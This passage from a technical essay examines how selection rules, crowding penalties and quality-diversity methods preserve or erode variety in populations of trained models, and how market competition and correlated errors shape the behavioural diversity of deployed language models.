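Doulazmi and colleagues measured reward but only inferred diversity. They did not report how many founders still had descendants, how much the agents' weights differed, or whether the agents behaved alike. Fixing the hyperparameters rules out one explanation for PBT's failures but leaves two others. PBT may have failed because its agents became too similar, or because selection on early reward picked the wrong agents to copy. A run that copied randomly chosen agents at the same rate would lose founders without favouring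 early success, so it could help distinguish these explanations.

### How often to copy

Doulazmi and colleagues also ran ordinary PBT with longer intervals between selection rounds. Selecting every 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid, and every 25 million worked best on HalfCheetah. Most of the PBT runs with longer intervals outperformed random search, which involves no copying.

The calculation with random ranks gives a sense of how much the interval affects ancestry in a run of a billion steps.

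| Steps between rounds | Number of rounds | Average number of founders with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1.3 |
| 25 million | 40 | 2.4 |
| 50 million | 20 | about 4 |

If some agents were consistently better than others, fewer founders would usually survive. The best intervals in the experiment were long enough that several lines of descent could plausibly last until the end. But longer intervals also give each agent more time to train before selection, which makes selection less likely to reward a short-term gain, so the result fits both accounts of PBT's failure.

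Chebykin and colleagues tested existing PBT variants with eight networks and likewise found that the best interval between rounds depended on the task. Intervals of 10% or 33% of the training budget worked best on Humanoid, and intervals of 1% or 3.3% worked best on Hopper. If two of the eight networks are replaced at random each round, all eight share a single ancestor after about 20 rounds on average. An interval of 1% allows about 100 rounds, so training on Hopper seems to work well even when all the networks share an ancestor.

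MF-PBT avoids choosing a single selection interval by dividing its 32 agents into four groups of eight, which undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Each group also compares the agents in its third-best quarter with agents from the other groups and may replace them with better ones. If the better agent comes from a slower group, the program copies both its weights and hyperparameters. If it comes from a faster group, the program copies only the weights and takes the hyperparameters from the receiving group's own best agent. This prevents a learning rate that has fallen too early from spreading to the slower groups.

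MF-PBT performed worse when it always copied hyperparameters along with weights, and also when the groups were completely separate. It does not guarantee that several lines of descent survive, because weights can pass between all the groups. But it can slow their loss, since the slowest group undergoes selection only 20 times in a billion steps.

A larger population was not a reliable substitute. On Humanoid, both methods gained a lot when the population grew from 16 to 32 agents. With 64, MF-PBT improved a little more, but ordinary PBT got worse. Chance cannot explain that decline, because doubling the population roughly doubles the time it takes for all agents to descend from a single ancestor by chance alone. Doulazmi and colleagues suggest that a large population quickly finds a fairly good solution, which selection then spreads through the population. With 80 agents, PBT improved greatly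 on Hopper, but the larger population was not enough on Walker2D.

Saving earlier agents did not reliably help either. Doulazmi and colleagues tested a version of PBT that stores the 16 best agents so far and returns them to the population every 50 rounds. On Hopper, this repaired sudden drops in performance. On Humanoid, the stored agents soon all came from the same local optimum, so returning them added nothing new to select from.

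## Selection rules that keep several types alive

A developer can give rare types an advantage over common ones by lowering a variant's fitness when many others resemble it. If this *crowding penalty* is strong enough, it can split a population even when the underlying score has a single peak. Slower selection rounds, larger populations and saved agents can delay the loss of diversity, but they don't give rare types this advantage.

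### When a crowding penalty splits the population

Let the base score be a₀x², with a₀ negative, so that the optimum is at 0. Define the similarity of variants x and y as exp(−(x − y)²/(2s²)), a bell curve (or Gaussian) in the distance between them. It equals 1 for identical variants, 0.61 at a distance of s and 0.14 at 2s. Subtracting c times a variant's average similarity to the population gives the fitness

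f(x) = a₀x² − c ∫ exp(−(x − y)²/(2s²)) p(y) dy.

For a cluster much narrower than s, the similarity is close to 1 − (x − y)²/(2s²). Multiplying out the square gives a quadratic payoff with

a = a₀ + c/(2s²), b = −c/s², 2a + b = 2a₀.

The penalty cancels out of 2a + b, so a tight cluster still moves toward the optimum. Once it is there, a decides whether it stays together, and a is positive when

c > 2|a₀|s².

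With a₀ = −1 and s = 0.5, the threshold is c = 0.5. A weaker penalty only slows the narrowing. At c = 0.4, a is −0.2, so a population of a given variance narrows at a fifth of its rate without the penalty but still ends as one type.

Champagnat and Méléard (2008), in *Polymorphic evolution sequence and evolutionary branching*, study a similar model in which the population size can also change. The birth rate is a bell curve centred on trait 0, and competition between two individuals is a bell curve in the distance between their traits. Their simulated populations start at −1, gather around 0, and then split if the competition curve is narrower than the birth-rate curve, but not if it is wider. Expanding both curves near 0 turns the threshold above into this condition.

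### Why the clusters stop inside the range

On a bounded range, the quadratic approximation sends the two types to the ends, because it lets the relief from crowding grow with the square of the distance. Under the full Gaussian, a variant can gain at most c by moving away from the others, while its loss of base score keeps growing. Two equal clusters therefore stop at a distance from the optimum of

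z = s√(½ ln(c/c*)), where c* = 2|a₀|s² is the threshold.

For a₀ = −1 and s = 0.5, the outcomes are:

| c | a | Quadratic approximation on [−1, 1] | Full Gaussian | Average base score, full Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | One type at 0 | One type at 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Types at −1 and 1 | Types at −0.29 and 0.29 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 3 | Types at −1 and 1 | Types at −0.50, 0 and 0.50 | −0.19 |

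The third type appears at about c = 1.65, when the two clusters are far enough apart for a variant midway between them to outscore both. At c = 2, the middle type makes up 24% of the population and the outer two make up 38% each.

The shape of the similarity function matters as much as its width. *How Gaussian competition leads to lumpy or uniform species distributions* (Pigolotti, López and colleagues, 2008) simulates 200 species competing along a trait axis where every position is equally good. The species stay evenly spread when similarity falls off sharply from a pointed peak, but form clusters separated by gaps when the function has a flat top and steep sides. The Gaussian is exactly on the border between these two cases, and cutting off its tails was enough to produce clusters.

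A peaked base score can change this result. When the base score is a₀x² and similarity is Gaussian, the population must end in separate clusters. If fitness were equal across a short interval, the smoothness of the Gaussian would make it equal everywhere, which is impossible because the base score falls without limit. But *Species competition* (2008) shows that a continuous spread is possible in an ecological model if the number of individuals each trait value can support follows a Gaussian wider than the competition curve.

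The quadratic threshold can also fail to predict a split. Bagnoli and Bezzi's *Speciation as Pattern Formation by Competition in a Smooth Fitness Landscape* uses a base score that is a parabola near its peak but approaches a straight line further out. In one run, *a* is slightly negative (−0.0014), yet three types coexist. A variant one unit from the centre loses more base score than it gains from reduced crowding, but a variant two units away gains more than it loses. The population can therefore split once mutation produces the more distant variant.

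Crowding keeps the fitness of the three types nearly equal despite their different base scores, because a type that becomes too common loses fitness.

### Penalising similarity and rewarding novelty

Fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed in the 1980s, divides a variant's score by a measure of how many others are like it. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) gives a common form:

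shared fitness = F(i) / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ), with sh(d) = 1 − (d/r)ⁿ up to a radius r and 0 beyond it.

Here F(i) is the variant's original score, dᵢⱼ is its distance from variant j, and n sets the shape. Suppose 32 networks occupy two distant peaks with scores of 10 and 6. Shared fitness is equal when 20 networks are on the higher peak and 12 are on the lower, since 10/20 = 6/12. Ordinary selection would eventually leave all 32 on the higher peak.

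For n = 2, expanding the formula around a single peak of height H adds H/r² to a and subtracts 2H/r² from b. The population therefore splits if H exceeds |a₀|r². Adding 10 to every score has no effect under the replicator equation, but here it raises H and can turn one type into two. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015) warns about this kind of dependence because the sharing function links scores to distances that should be independent of them.

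Novelty selection rewards distance instead of penalising similarity. If a variant's novelty is its average squared distance from the population, adding w times that novelty to the score changes a to a₀ + w and b to −2w. A crowding penalty makes the same changes near the peak, with c/(2s²) in place of w. But squared distance has no upper limit, so novelty selection moves the types to the ends of the range.

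*Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) added a bounded form of novelty selection to PBT. The method, EPBT, trains 40 image classifiers and normally keeps the best 20 unchanged in each generation. Every five generations it switches novelty selection on or off. When novelty selection is on, EPBT keeps the 20 most novel of the 30 highest-scoring networks. Two networks count as different if they classify different images correctly in a random sample of 400.

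This distance shrinks as the networks improve. Two networks that each misclassify 20 of the 400 images can differ on at most 40 of them, and two perfect networks cannot differ on any. A network can also look novel by making more mistakes, so the program first removes the ten lowest-scoring networks.

On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, EPBT reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for PBT and 92.4% for a single network with a hand-designed learning-rate schedule. But EPBT also evolves the training objective, mixes hyperparameters between networks, and trains the networks partly on the best one's predictions. Liang and colleagues did not test EPBT without novelty selection, so the gain is weak evidence that novelty selection helps.

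### One winner per niche

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of good but different solutions. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides the possible solutions into a grid according to chosen descriptors. A new solution enters its cell only if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a lower score (*DéjàQ*, 2026). *DéjàQ* uses the method to evolve training questions for a language model.

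MAP-Elites changes the average f̄ in the replicator equation, because a variant has to beat only the others in its own cell. It leaves a and b unchanged. Selection on a fixed score still leaves only one variant in each cell, but variants in different cells don't compete, so a poor solution survives indefinitely if nothing better arrives in its cell.

Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, applied this idea to language models with 8 billion parameters. They started from three specialists, in coding, database queries and operating-system tasks, and created new models by merging the weights of two parents. Each of three archives used one skill as the score and the other two as descriptors. With 15 levels per descriptor, each archive had 225 cells, which held one model each.

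After 1,200 generations, they merged the best model from each archive into one. It averaged 52.4% on the three tasks, compared with 47.0% for a model fine-tuned on all the data together. The archives were used to produce a single good model, so a developer can keep variety during a search without deploying it. They tested the effects of the rotation of skills, the mutation method and the choice of parents, but did not test the method without the archives.

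### Competition for questions

A developer can also create crowding without defining a distance, by limiting the total reward that a population can receive for each test question. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) uses this rule in M2N2, a model-merging method from Sakana AI. If ten models answer a question correctly, each gets a tenth of a point, whereas a model that is the only one to answer correctly gets the whole point.

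Consider a test with 60 maths questions and 40 shopping questions. A maths specialist answers all the maths questions and none of the shopping questions, and a shopping specialist does the reverse. A generalist answers 40 maths questions and 30 shopping questions. Under ordinary scoring, the generalist wins with 70 points. Under M2N2's rule, the population settles at 40% maths specialists, 40% generalists and 20% shopping specialists, because all three types then score the same. If the maths specialists became rarer, each would score more on the 20 maths questions that only they can answer.

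In the replicator equation, this makes a type's fitness fall as it becomes more common, just as a negative b does. How many types survive depends on which questions each can answer. A model that answered all 100 questions would replace all three types, because no specialist would be the only one able to answer any question.

### Experiments with populations of language models

Abrantes and colleagues merged a maths model and a web-shopping agent, each with 7 billion parameters. Every method used 1,000 evaluations on the training tasks, and M2N2 kept an archive of 15 models. M2N2 also pairs parents with complementary strengths, a rule called attraction. The table gives the average of three runs.

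| Method | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Genetic algorithm without competition | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |

The closest test of the diversity rule compares the second and third rows, which differ by 3.0 points. The genetic algorithm's archive collapsed to nearly a single solution. M2N2's archive became more varied early on and then gradually less so, as weak models disappeared and their strengths combined in other models. The best merged model still scored far below the original maths specialist's 74.2 on maths.

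Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, tested a diversity rule by running their system, AC/DC, without it. AC/DC keeps 16 merged models while a larger language model writes new tasks for them. It always retains the model with the highest score. It chooses the others for solving tasks that higher-scoring models fail, comparing each candidate with the three higher-scoring models to which it adds the fewest solved tasks.

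After 50 generations, the program selects three or eight models from those it has saved. Dai and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of benchmark questions that at least one selected model answers correctly. Removing the diversity rule lowered coverage by 2.4 points with three models and 0.9 points with eight. The final selection also favours models that complement one another, so the drop may understate the rule's effect. Removing the filter that excludes models producing gibberish lowered coverage about as much as removing the diversity rule.

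Dai and colleagues also compared the eight evolved models with one ordinary model that answered each question eight times with some randomness. Averaged over four model families, the evolved models' coverage was only 2.0 points higher. When a judge or reward model had to pick one of the eight answers, the advantage fell to about 1 point. Repeated attempts by a single model therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of a varied population.

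### What variety costs

A diversity rule usually lowers the average score, since it keeps variants that ordinary selection would remove. In the example with 100 questions, the mixed population averages 60 correct answers per model, compared with 70 for a population of generalists. The effect can be larger when competition is indirect. In simulations of one form of indirect competition, *Modes of competition and the fitness of evolved populations* (2014) found species with below-average fitness, often close to the worst points of the landscape.

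The outcome also depends on how the developer measures difference. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes a version of fitness sharing that compares strings of zeros and ones by how many ones they contain. Under that measure, 1100 and 0011 count as identical, although they differ in every position. Abrantes and colleagues found a similar problem with MAP-Elites when they evolved classifiers of handwritten digits. They defined the grid by accuracy on odd and even digits, which reserved places for networks that were bad at both.

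M2N2 does not use an explicit distance between models, so the choice of test questions determines which differences count. If a test has no questions about medicine, two models with very different medical knowledge compete as if they were the same. M2N2 also needs a separate score for each question, so it cannot use a measure that only rates a model's outputs as a whole.

A rule protects only the variety it measures. A crowding penalty on learning rates, for example, can keep several learning rates in a population whose networks all descend from one founder. *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026) reports that fitness sharing increased the distances between problems designed by a language model, but it measured those distances with the same features the sharing rule used. The result shows that the rule worked as intended, but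 not whether the problems differed in other ways.

The size of an archive can also be a misleading measure of its diversity. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a system that evolves recommendations, the archive grew throughout the run, but the average difference in meaning between its entries hardly changed after about 100 evaluations. The new entries were distinct from their nearest neighbours but filled in a region the archive already covered.

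A weakness of coverage is that guessing increases it. Abrantes and colleagues calculate that if 20 classifiers each pick one of ten digits at random, at least one will be right for 87.8% of images. Dai and colleagues removed the answer options from their multiple-choice benchmarks for this reason.

### When variety is worth the cost

Accepting a lower average score is easiest to justify when the score is only a proxy. Suppose again that the score is −x² while true value is −(x − 1)². Ordinary selection leaves every variant at 0, with a true value of −1. A crowding penalty with c = 2 and s = 0.5 leaves types at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, whose true values are −2.25, −1 and −0.25. Average true value falls to −1.19, but the type at 0.5 is much better than the variants in the monoculture.

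To benefit, the developer has to find out which type that is. Measuring the true value of three finished designs may be feasible even if measuring it at every round of selection is not. If the developer instead deploys all three at random, or chooses among them with the same proxy, the variety is useless or harmful. Variety also does not help if the proxy is wrong about a trait that the crowding penalty ignores.

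Variety can also help when the score has several peaks, since a population that settles on the first good peak may never find a better one. In the digit experiment, Abrantes and colleagues varied the strength of competition in M2N2. Weaker competition gave better results early in the run, but the population then converged sooner on a worse solution. PBT shows the same conflict between short-term and long-term performance.

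But a diversity rule does not guarantee that a population will find the peaks. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, analysed two rules on a problem with optima at opposite ends of the search space. In probabilistic crowding, a new solution competes only with its parent, and each survives with a probability proportional to its score. If the scores are 60 and 61, the better one wins 50.4% of the time. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt proved that this selection is too weak to find even a reasonably good solution in any practical time. In restricted tournament selection, a new solution competes with the most similar of several randomly chosen members of the population, and the better one survives. This rule finds both optima efficiently if enough members are chosen, but fails if too few are.

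*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) provides evidence that variety helps against a poor proxy, though it studies the answers of one model instead of a population of models. The training has no answer key, so it rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts. An answer therefore gains fitness as it becomes more common (positive frequency dependence), and a wrong majority can reinforce itself. A second reward term favours attempts whose reasoning differs from the others'.

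After training on 500 mathematics problems, the model solved 43.2% of the problems from a harder 2024 competition in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 27.0% without the novelty term. On the 2025 competition, removing the term lowered the figure from 41.9% to 34.8%. When the model trained on the 2024 competition problems instead, removing either of two other components that support variety lowered results on several measures more than removing the novelty term did. The value of the novelty term therefore depended on how much variety the training data already produced.

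## How selection acts on deployed models

Once models are on sale, no program ranks them and copies the winners. Customers choose among them, and the market itself grows. The shares still obey the replicator equation. If the use of model i grows at rate gᵢ, and ḡ is the average growth rate weighted by use, then the model's share sᵢ changes at the rate

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

As with two types of network, a model can lose most of its share while its revenue hardly changes, because share is a ratio. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked 28 leading model versions, each a fixed set of weights, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to most developers' models through one connection. All 28 were still on sale a year after launch. Between the ages of 4 and 52 weeks, the typical version's revenue fell by 8%. The marketplace's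 total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the version's share fell by about 91%.

Since gᵢ is just the growth that occurred, the equation fits any sales history, even a random one. It can predict growth only if a model's traits determine its growth rate by a rule that stays the same over time. A developer who estimates a and b from spring market shares therefore has to check them against autumn shares.

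Shares also don't show where a model's users came from. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some releases on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others took use from rivals. A rival's share falls in both cases, though in the first it may not have lost any customers.

### Switching, retirement and imitation

A model can gain share in two ways, which correspond to Taylor and Jonker's two kinds of growth. The applications built on it can attract more traffic, much as an animal leaves offspring, or applications can switch to it from another model. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects using usage records from 277 applications. Switching within applications accounted for 116% of the share that leading versions lost in their first six months. The figure exceeds 100% because applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, which offset part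 of the loss.

Customers take time to switch because they have to test a new version on their own work. About half of the adjustment happens within five and a half weeks. In its own consumer app, a developer usually changes the default model on release, so use shifts at once, whether or not users prefer the new model. The growth rate there measures the developer's decision.

Retirement removes a model altogether, which the replicator equation never does. Zhang and colleagues found a median service life of 16 months for 141 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. By the time of shutdown, a typical version had only about 1% of its peak share, so retirement mostly removes models that customers have already stopped using. It still matters if customers' preferences shift back, because a model with 1% of its peak share can grow again, but a withdrawn one cannot unless its developer restores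 it.

A developer's next release acts as an altered copy of its last one. Developers reuse their own data and methods, and they can also imitate a rival's style or features or train on its outputs. This inheritance lasts much longer than any single version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version loses 96% of its share in a year, whereas a developer that has pulled ahead in capability loses only about 40% to 50% of its lead.

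### Why the better model does not take the whole market

Under the replicator equation with a fixed score, the best type eventually takes the whole population. In Zhang and colleagues' demand model, weaker AI models keep some share because customers differ in which model suits them. With price and other features equal, and once customers have had time to switch, a model's share is proportional to exp(θk), where k is its capability, estimated from benchmark scores, and θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability. They put θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, so a model one standard deviation ahead of a rival ends up with about 15 times the rival's share, and the ratio then stays constant.

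The formula exp(θk) has the same form as the replicator solution for a fixed score, exp(t·f(x)), with t fixed at θ. Because t does not grow, a peaked score leaves a permanent spread. For example, if a score of −x² in the same units replaced capability, and developers offered designs at every value of x, use would settle into a bell curve with a variance of 0.18.

A form of negative frequency dependence stops the narrowing. A model below its eventual share grows faster than the others, and this advantage shrinks as its share approaches that level. The effect depends on each model's own share rather than the population's mean trait, so the coefficient b does not capture it.

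More capability is always better in this demand model, so θ acts like d, the constant push toward higher x, and does not measure a or b either.

### What would make b positive or negative

Network effects can make b positive. Let x measure how closely a model follows a particular format for calling outside software. As more models adopt the format, programmers write more tools for it, and each model gains more by following it. Models on the market then move toward a common design, whether or not it is the best one.

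Users' reluctance to switch models can look like an advantage for common traits, but it slows every model's gains and losses, whether its traits are common or rare. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found signs of such reluctance in more than 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of OpenRouter traffic. About 40% of the users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were active in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later cohorts. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to a model being the first to solve a customer's problem, but early adopters may also be more committed users. An active user may have moved most of their work elsewhere, so a model can retain many users while rapidly losing share.

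Limited computing capacity could make b negative. If large models compete for the same scarce chips, each additional one makes the others slower or more expensive, which gives small models an advantage. Specialisation has a similar effect when many models serve one kind of customer and leave another kind poorly served.

Price competition should also penalise similarity, because customers can easily switch between similar models, but developers on OpenRouter rarely cut the price of an existing model. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues observed, and price changes explained almost none of the older versions' losses. The price of a given level of capability still fell by 71% a year, because new models offered more for the money.

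Customers' response to price is easy to underestimate because better models tend to cost more. Aubakirova and colleagues report that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Zhang and colleagues compare models of similar capability, and their main estimate is about 7% more use for the same price difference. They give reasons to think even that is too low.

They also checked directly for crowding. When a new model entered an application, existing models of similar capability lost no more share than dissimilar ones. The estimate is imprecise, and models can be alike in ways other than capability, but the result does not support a strong crowding penalty.

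### Competition among the people who use models

The market for what customers make with a model can also penalize similarity. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) analyzes producers who use AI tools to create content and earn less when others create the same thing. Suppose two producers each make one of two products, worth 3 and 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. If both always make the better product, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching alone. In the symmetric equilibrium, each makes the better product 80% of the time.

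They would serve more demand if that figure were 60%, with an expected total value of 3.8 instead of 3.6. Raghavan proves that this holds generally in the model. More competitors or heavier penalties for similarity increase variety, but never beyond what is best for everyone together.

When producers can also choose between tools, the tool that is best for a lone user can end up with the smaller share of users. Raghavan tested this with six small language models playing Scattergories, a game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S. In this version, players who gave the same valid answer split the point. A lone player would choose Llama 3.1 over Phi 3.5, because Llama's best answer was valid 92% of the time and Phi's 68%. With more players, most chose Phi 3.5 in equilibrium, because it could produce a wider range of valid answers.

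A benchmark that scores each model alone would have ranked the less popular one higher. In a related result, Raghavan compared four image generators and found that even the one that was worst on average kept some users once enough producers were competing.

The model takes the tools as given, so it leaves out developers' own decisions. It applies only where similar work by others reduces a user's gains. Raghavan's example is teachers who write problem sets with AI. One teacher's problems are just as useful when another teacher has similar ones, unless students can find the other teacher's solutions online. Similarity probably does little harm in much of programming either, since two companies that use the same model for their internal software hardly reduce each other's gains. Where products work better together, similarity is an advantage and the effect reverses.

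### New designs from outside the support

Selection by itself only redistributes use among the models already on sale. On OpenRouter, most of the change in use comes from new models. About eleven new versions a year arrive in the top tenth for capability. A leading version loses half its share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from other developers take about four fifths of what it loses. That fraction ranges from 76% to 90% depending on the reference group, and is about two thirds under a broader definition of a leading version.

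The demand model explains the speed. A version's own capability is fixed, so if its rivals' capability grows at rate g, the logarithm of its share falls at the rate

θ(1 − s)g,

where s is its current share. With θ = 2.74, g = 1.03 standard deviations a year and a typical s of 1.6%, the predicted loss is 94% in a year. Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 92% to all other products, without using θ or g in the calculation.

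The same formula, with separate estimates of θ and g for each use, gives mixed results for individual uses.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weekly fall in share, predicted | Weekly fall in share, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Technology | 22% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Science | 10% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Role-play | 10% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Finance | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
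| Translation | 0.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

The predictions are about right on average across all twelve uses, including for versions released after the period used to estimate θ. A link between traits and growth this stable allows the share equation to be used for prediction. The predictions clearly failed for one use, translation, where many customers were still adopting each version during its first year.

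New releases are larger changes than the small mutations in PBT. Zhang and colleagues argue that because testing and launching a model has a fixed cost, a developer saves up improvements until a release is worth that cost. Each developer therefore advances in jumps, and several developers on different schedules produce a nearly constant stream of new competitors.

### Concentration, specialisation and turnover

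A few models dominate at any one time. The ten largest versions took 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the median week between February 2024 and October 2026. In early 2025, one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took more than 80%, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Developers keep their positions longer than versions do. Zhang and colleagues estimated demand using data that ended in May 2026, and in the last quarter of that data, only three developers each had more than 5% of paid revenue.

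Usage of open-weight models has become less concentrated. Aubakirova and colleagues report that two DeepSeek models served over half of open-weight tokens in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model had more than a quarter, and five to seven had substantial shares. Together, open-weight models had grown to about a third of all tokens. Several of the researchers work at OpenRouter and the others at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have an interest in a market with many models. Zhang and colleagues' independent reconstruction from archived web pages also shows that the leading models change quickly.

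People also use different models for different tasks. In 2025, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Factors other than a model's traits also affect what it is used for. The use of xAI's models was mostly programming until late November 2025, when other uses grew noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues link this change to a promotion that gave the model away through consumer apps.

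A market can be divided by task even if many customers each use only one model. Fradkin found that applications commonly used several models, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses more detailed OpenRouter records up to April 2026, found that only 35.8% used two or more and that the typical application sent all its tokens to one. Both findings could be true if large applications use several models while most small ones use one. How many models an application uses affects what a market share means, because an application that uses one model for code and another for conversation can keep both in business, even if neither would win all its traffic.

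All these figures come from one marketplace, whose customers can change models by editing a line of text. Companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly. The figures also leave out consumer apps, where the developer's choice of default matters most.

### Following a moving optimum

Customers' tastes can change while the models stay the same. Under a fixed quadratic score, the mean trait m moves toward the optimum x* at a rate of 2|a|V(x* − m), where V is the variance. If the optimum moves at a steady speed v, the gap stops growing when the mean moves at the same speed. Setting 2|a|V(x* − m) equal to v gives

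lag = v/(2|a|V).

*Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (2014) credits an equivalent formula to the biologists Lynch and Lande in 1993.

Suppose the ideal formality of a chatbot rises by 0.1 a month, with a = −1 and time in months. If V = 0.5, the average chatbot trails the ideal by 0.1. If V = 0.05, it trails by 1, and the resulting loss in score is 100 times as large because it grows with the square of the gap. If every chatbot has the same formality, V is zero. Customers who want a more formal chatbot have none to switch to, so the mean stays fixed and the gap grows by 0.1 every month.

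The lag stays constant only if the variance does. In the genetic model of *Polygenic adaptation in changing environments* (2018), the variance eventually falls as the population follows the optimum, and the lag grows. New variation can prevent this, but with the same trade-off between lag and spread as in PBT. *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) also describes this trade-off.

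For the quadratic score, the population's mean score falls below the maximum by |a|V because of the spread, plus v²/(4|a|V²) because of the lag. The total shortfall is smallest when V³ = v²/(2a²), where the spread contributes twice as much as the lag. If the optimum moves eight times as fast, the best variance is four times as large.

Developers can do better than random mutation if they can see where tastes are going. Suppose a fraction r of all use moves each month to new models released exactly at the current optimum. The lag then falls to v/(2|a|V + r). In the example with V = 0.05, an r of 0.3 reduces the lag from 1 to 0.25 if the variance stays the same. Leading versions lose share on OpenRouter at close to this rate, but their replacements may not be at the optimum. If developers all aim at the same misleading proxy, new releases will move the market toward the wrong point faster.

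### When firms choose their positions

Selection needs no foresight, but a large developer can anticipate its rivals' reactions. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling analysed such choices using two sellers on a line, and argued that they would tend to gather at the centre. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that the argument fails because no prices are stable when the sellers are too close together. Each could take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other.

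They then changed one assumption, making a customer's travel cost proportional to the square of the distance. Let customers be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let each buy from the firm with the lower total of price and travel cost, where travelling a distance z costs cz². For chatbots, distance can represent the mismatch between the style a customer wants and the style on offer. The firms choose positions x₁ < x₂ first and prices afterwards. In equilibrium, and with no production costs, the left-hand firm's price and profit are

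price = c(x₂ − x₁)(2 + x₁ + x₂)/3,

profit = c(x₂ − x₁)(2 + x₁ + x₂)²/18.

With the firms at 0 and 1, each charges c, serves half the customers and earns 0.50c. If the left-hand firm moves to 0.25, its share rises to 54%. But the firms now compete harder on price, so its price falls to 0.81c and its profit to 0.44c. The same reasoning applies to every pair of positions, so the firms move to opposite ends.

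This resembles the dimorphic population that selection produces when a is positive and b is negative, but here the firms separate to protect their prices, and they can do so immediately, without any initial variety. Selection on share would instead favour moving inward, because a firm that does so gains customers while losing profit.

The result also depends on firms being able to set prices. If both chatbots are free, a firm that moves from 0 to 0.25 raises its share from 50% to 62.5% without losing revenue to price competition. If the firms earn money in proportion to their number of users, perhaps from advertising, both move inward until they meet at the centre. Two developers could therefore offer similar free chatbots and quite different paid ones.

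Adding a competitor midway between two others would help distinguish deliberate positioning from selection. With firms at 0 and 1, a third firm at 0.5 charging the same price would serve half the market. But when selection has split a population between two ends, a variant in the middle scores below both and dies out.

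## How alike deployed models are, and why

Market shares measure how concentrated use is, but not whether rival models behave differently. Ten models with a tenth of the market each would still be a behavioural monoculture if they gave the same answers. The number of products is even less informative, because a tutoring app and a customer-service chatbot can both use the same underlying model.

### Correcting for accuracy

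Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions. They also pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they agree on 81.3%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy agree on only 33.3%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

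(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On CAPA, a measure of model similarity, a score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Two models that agree on 90% of four-option questions score 0.46 if both are 90% accurate, but 0.85 if both are 50% accurate. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probabilities that the models assign to each option, which can differ even when the models choose the same answer.

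Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They take the questions that two models both get wrong and count how often the models give the same wrong answer.

### Shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared models' existing answers on two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, shared architectures.

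Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

Newer models also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%, so pairwise comparisons can understate how often every model fails at once. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the 5.2% figure noticeably.

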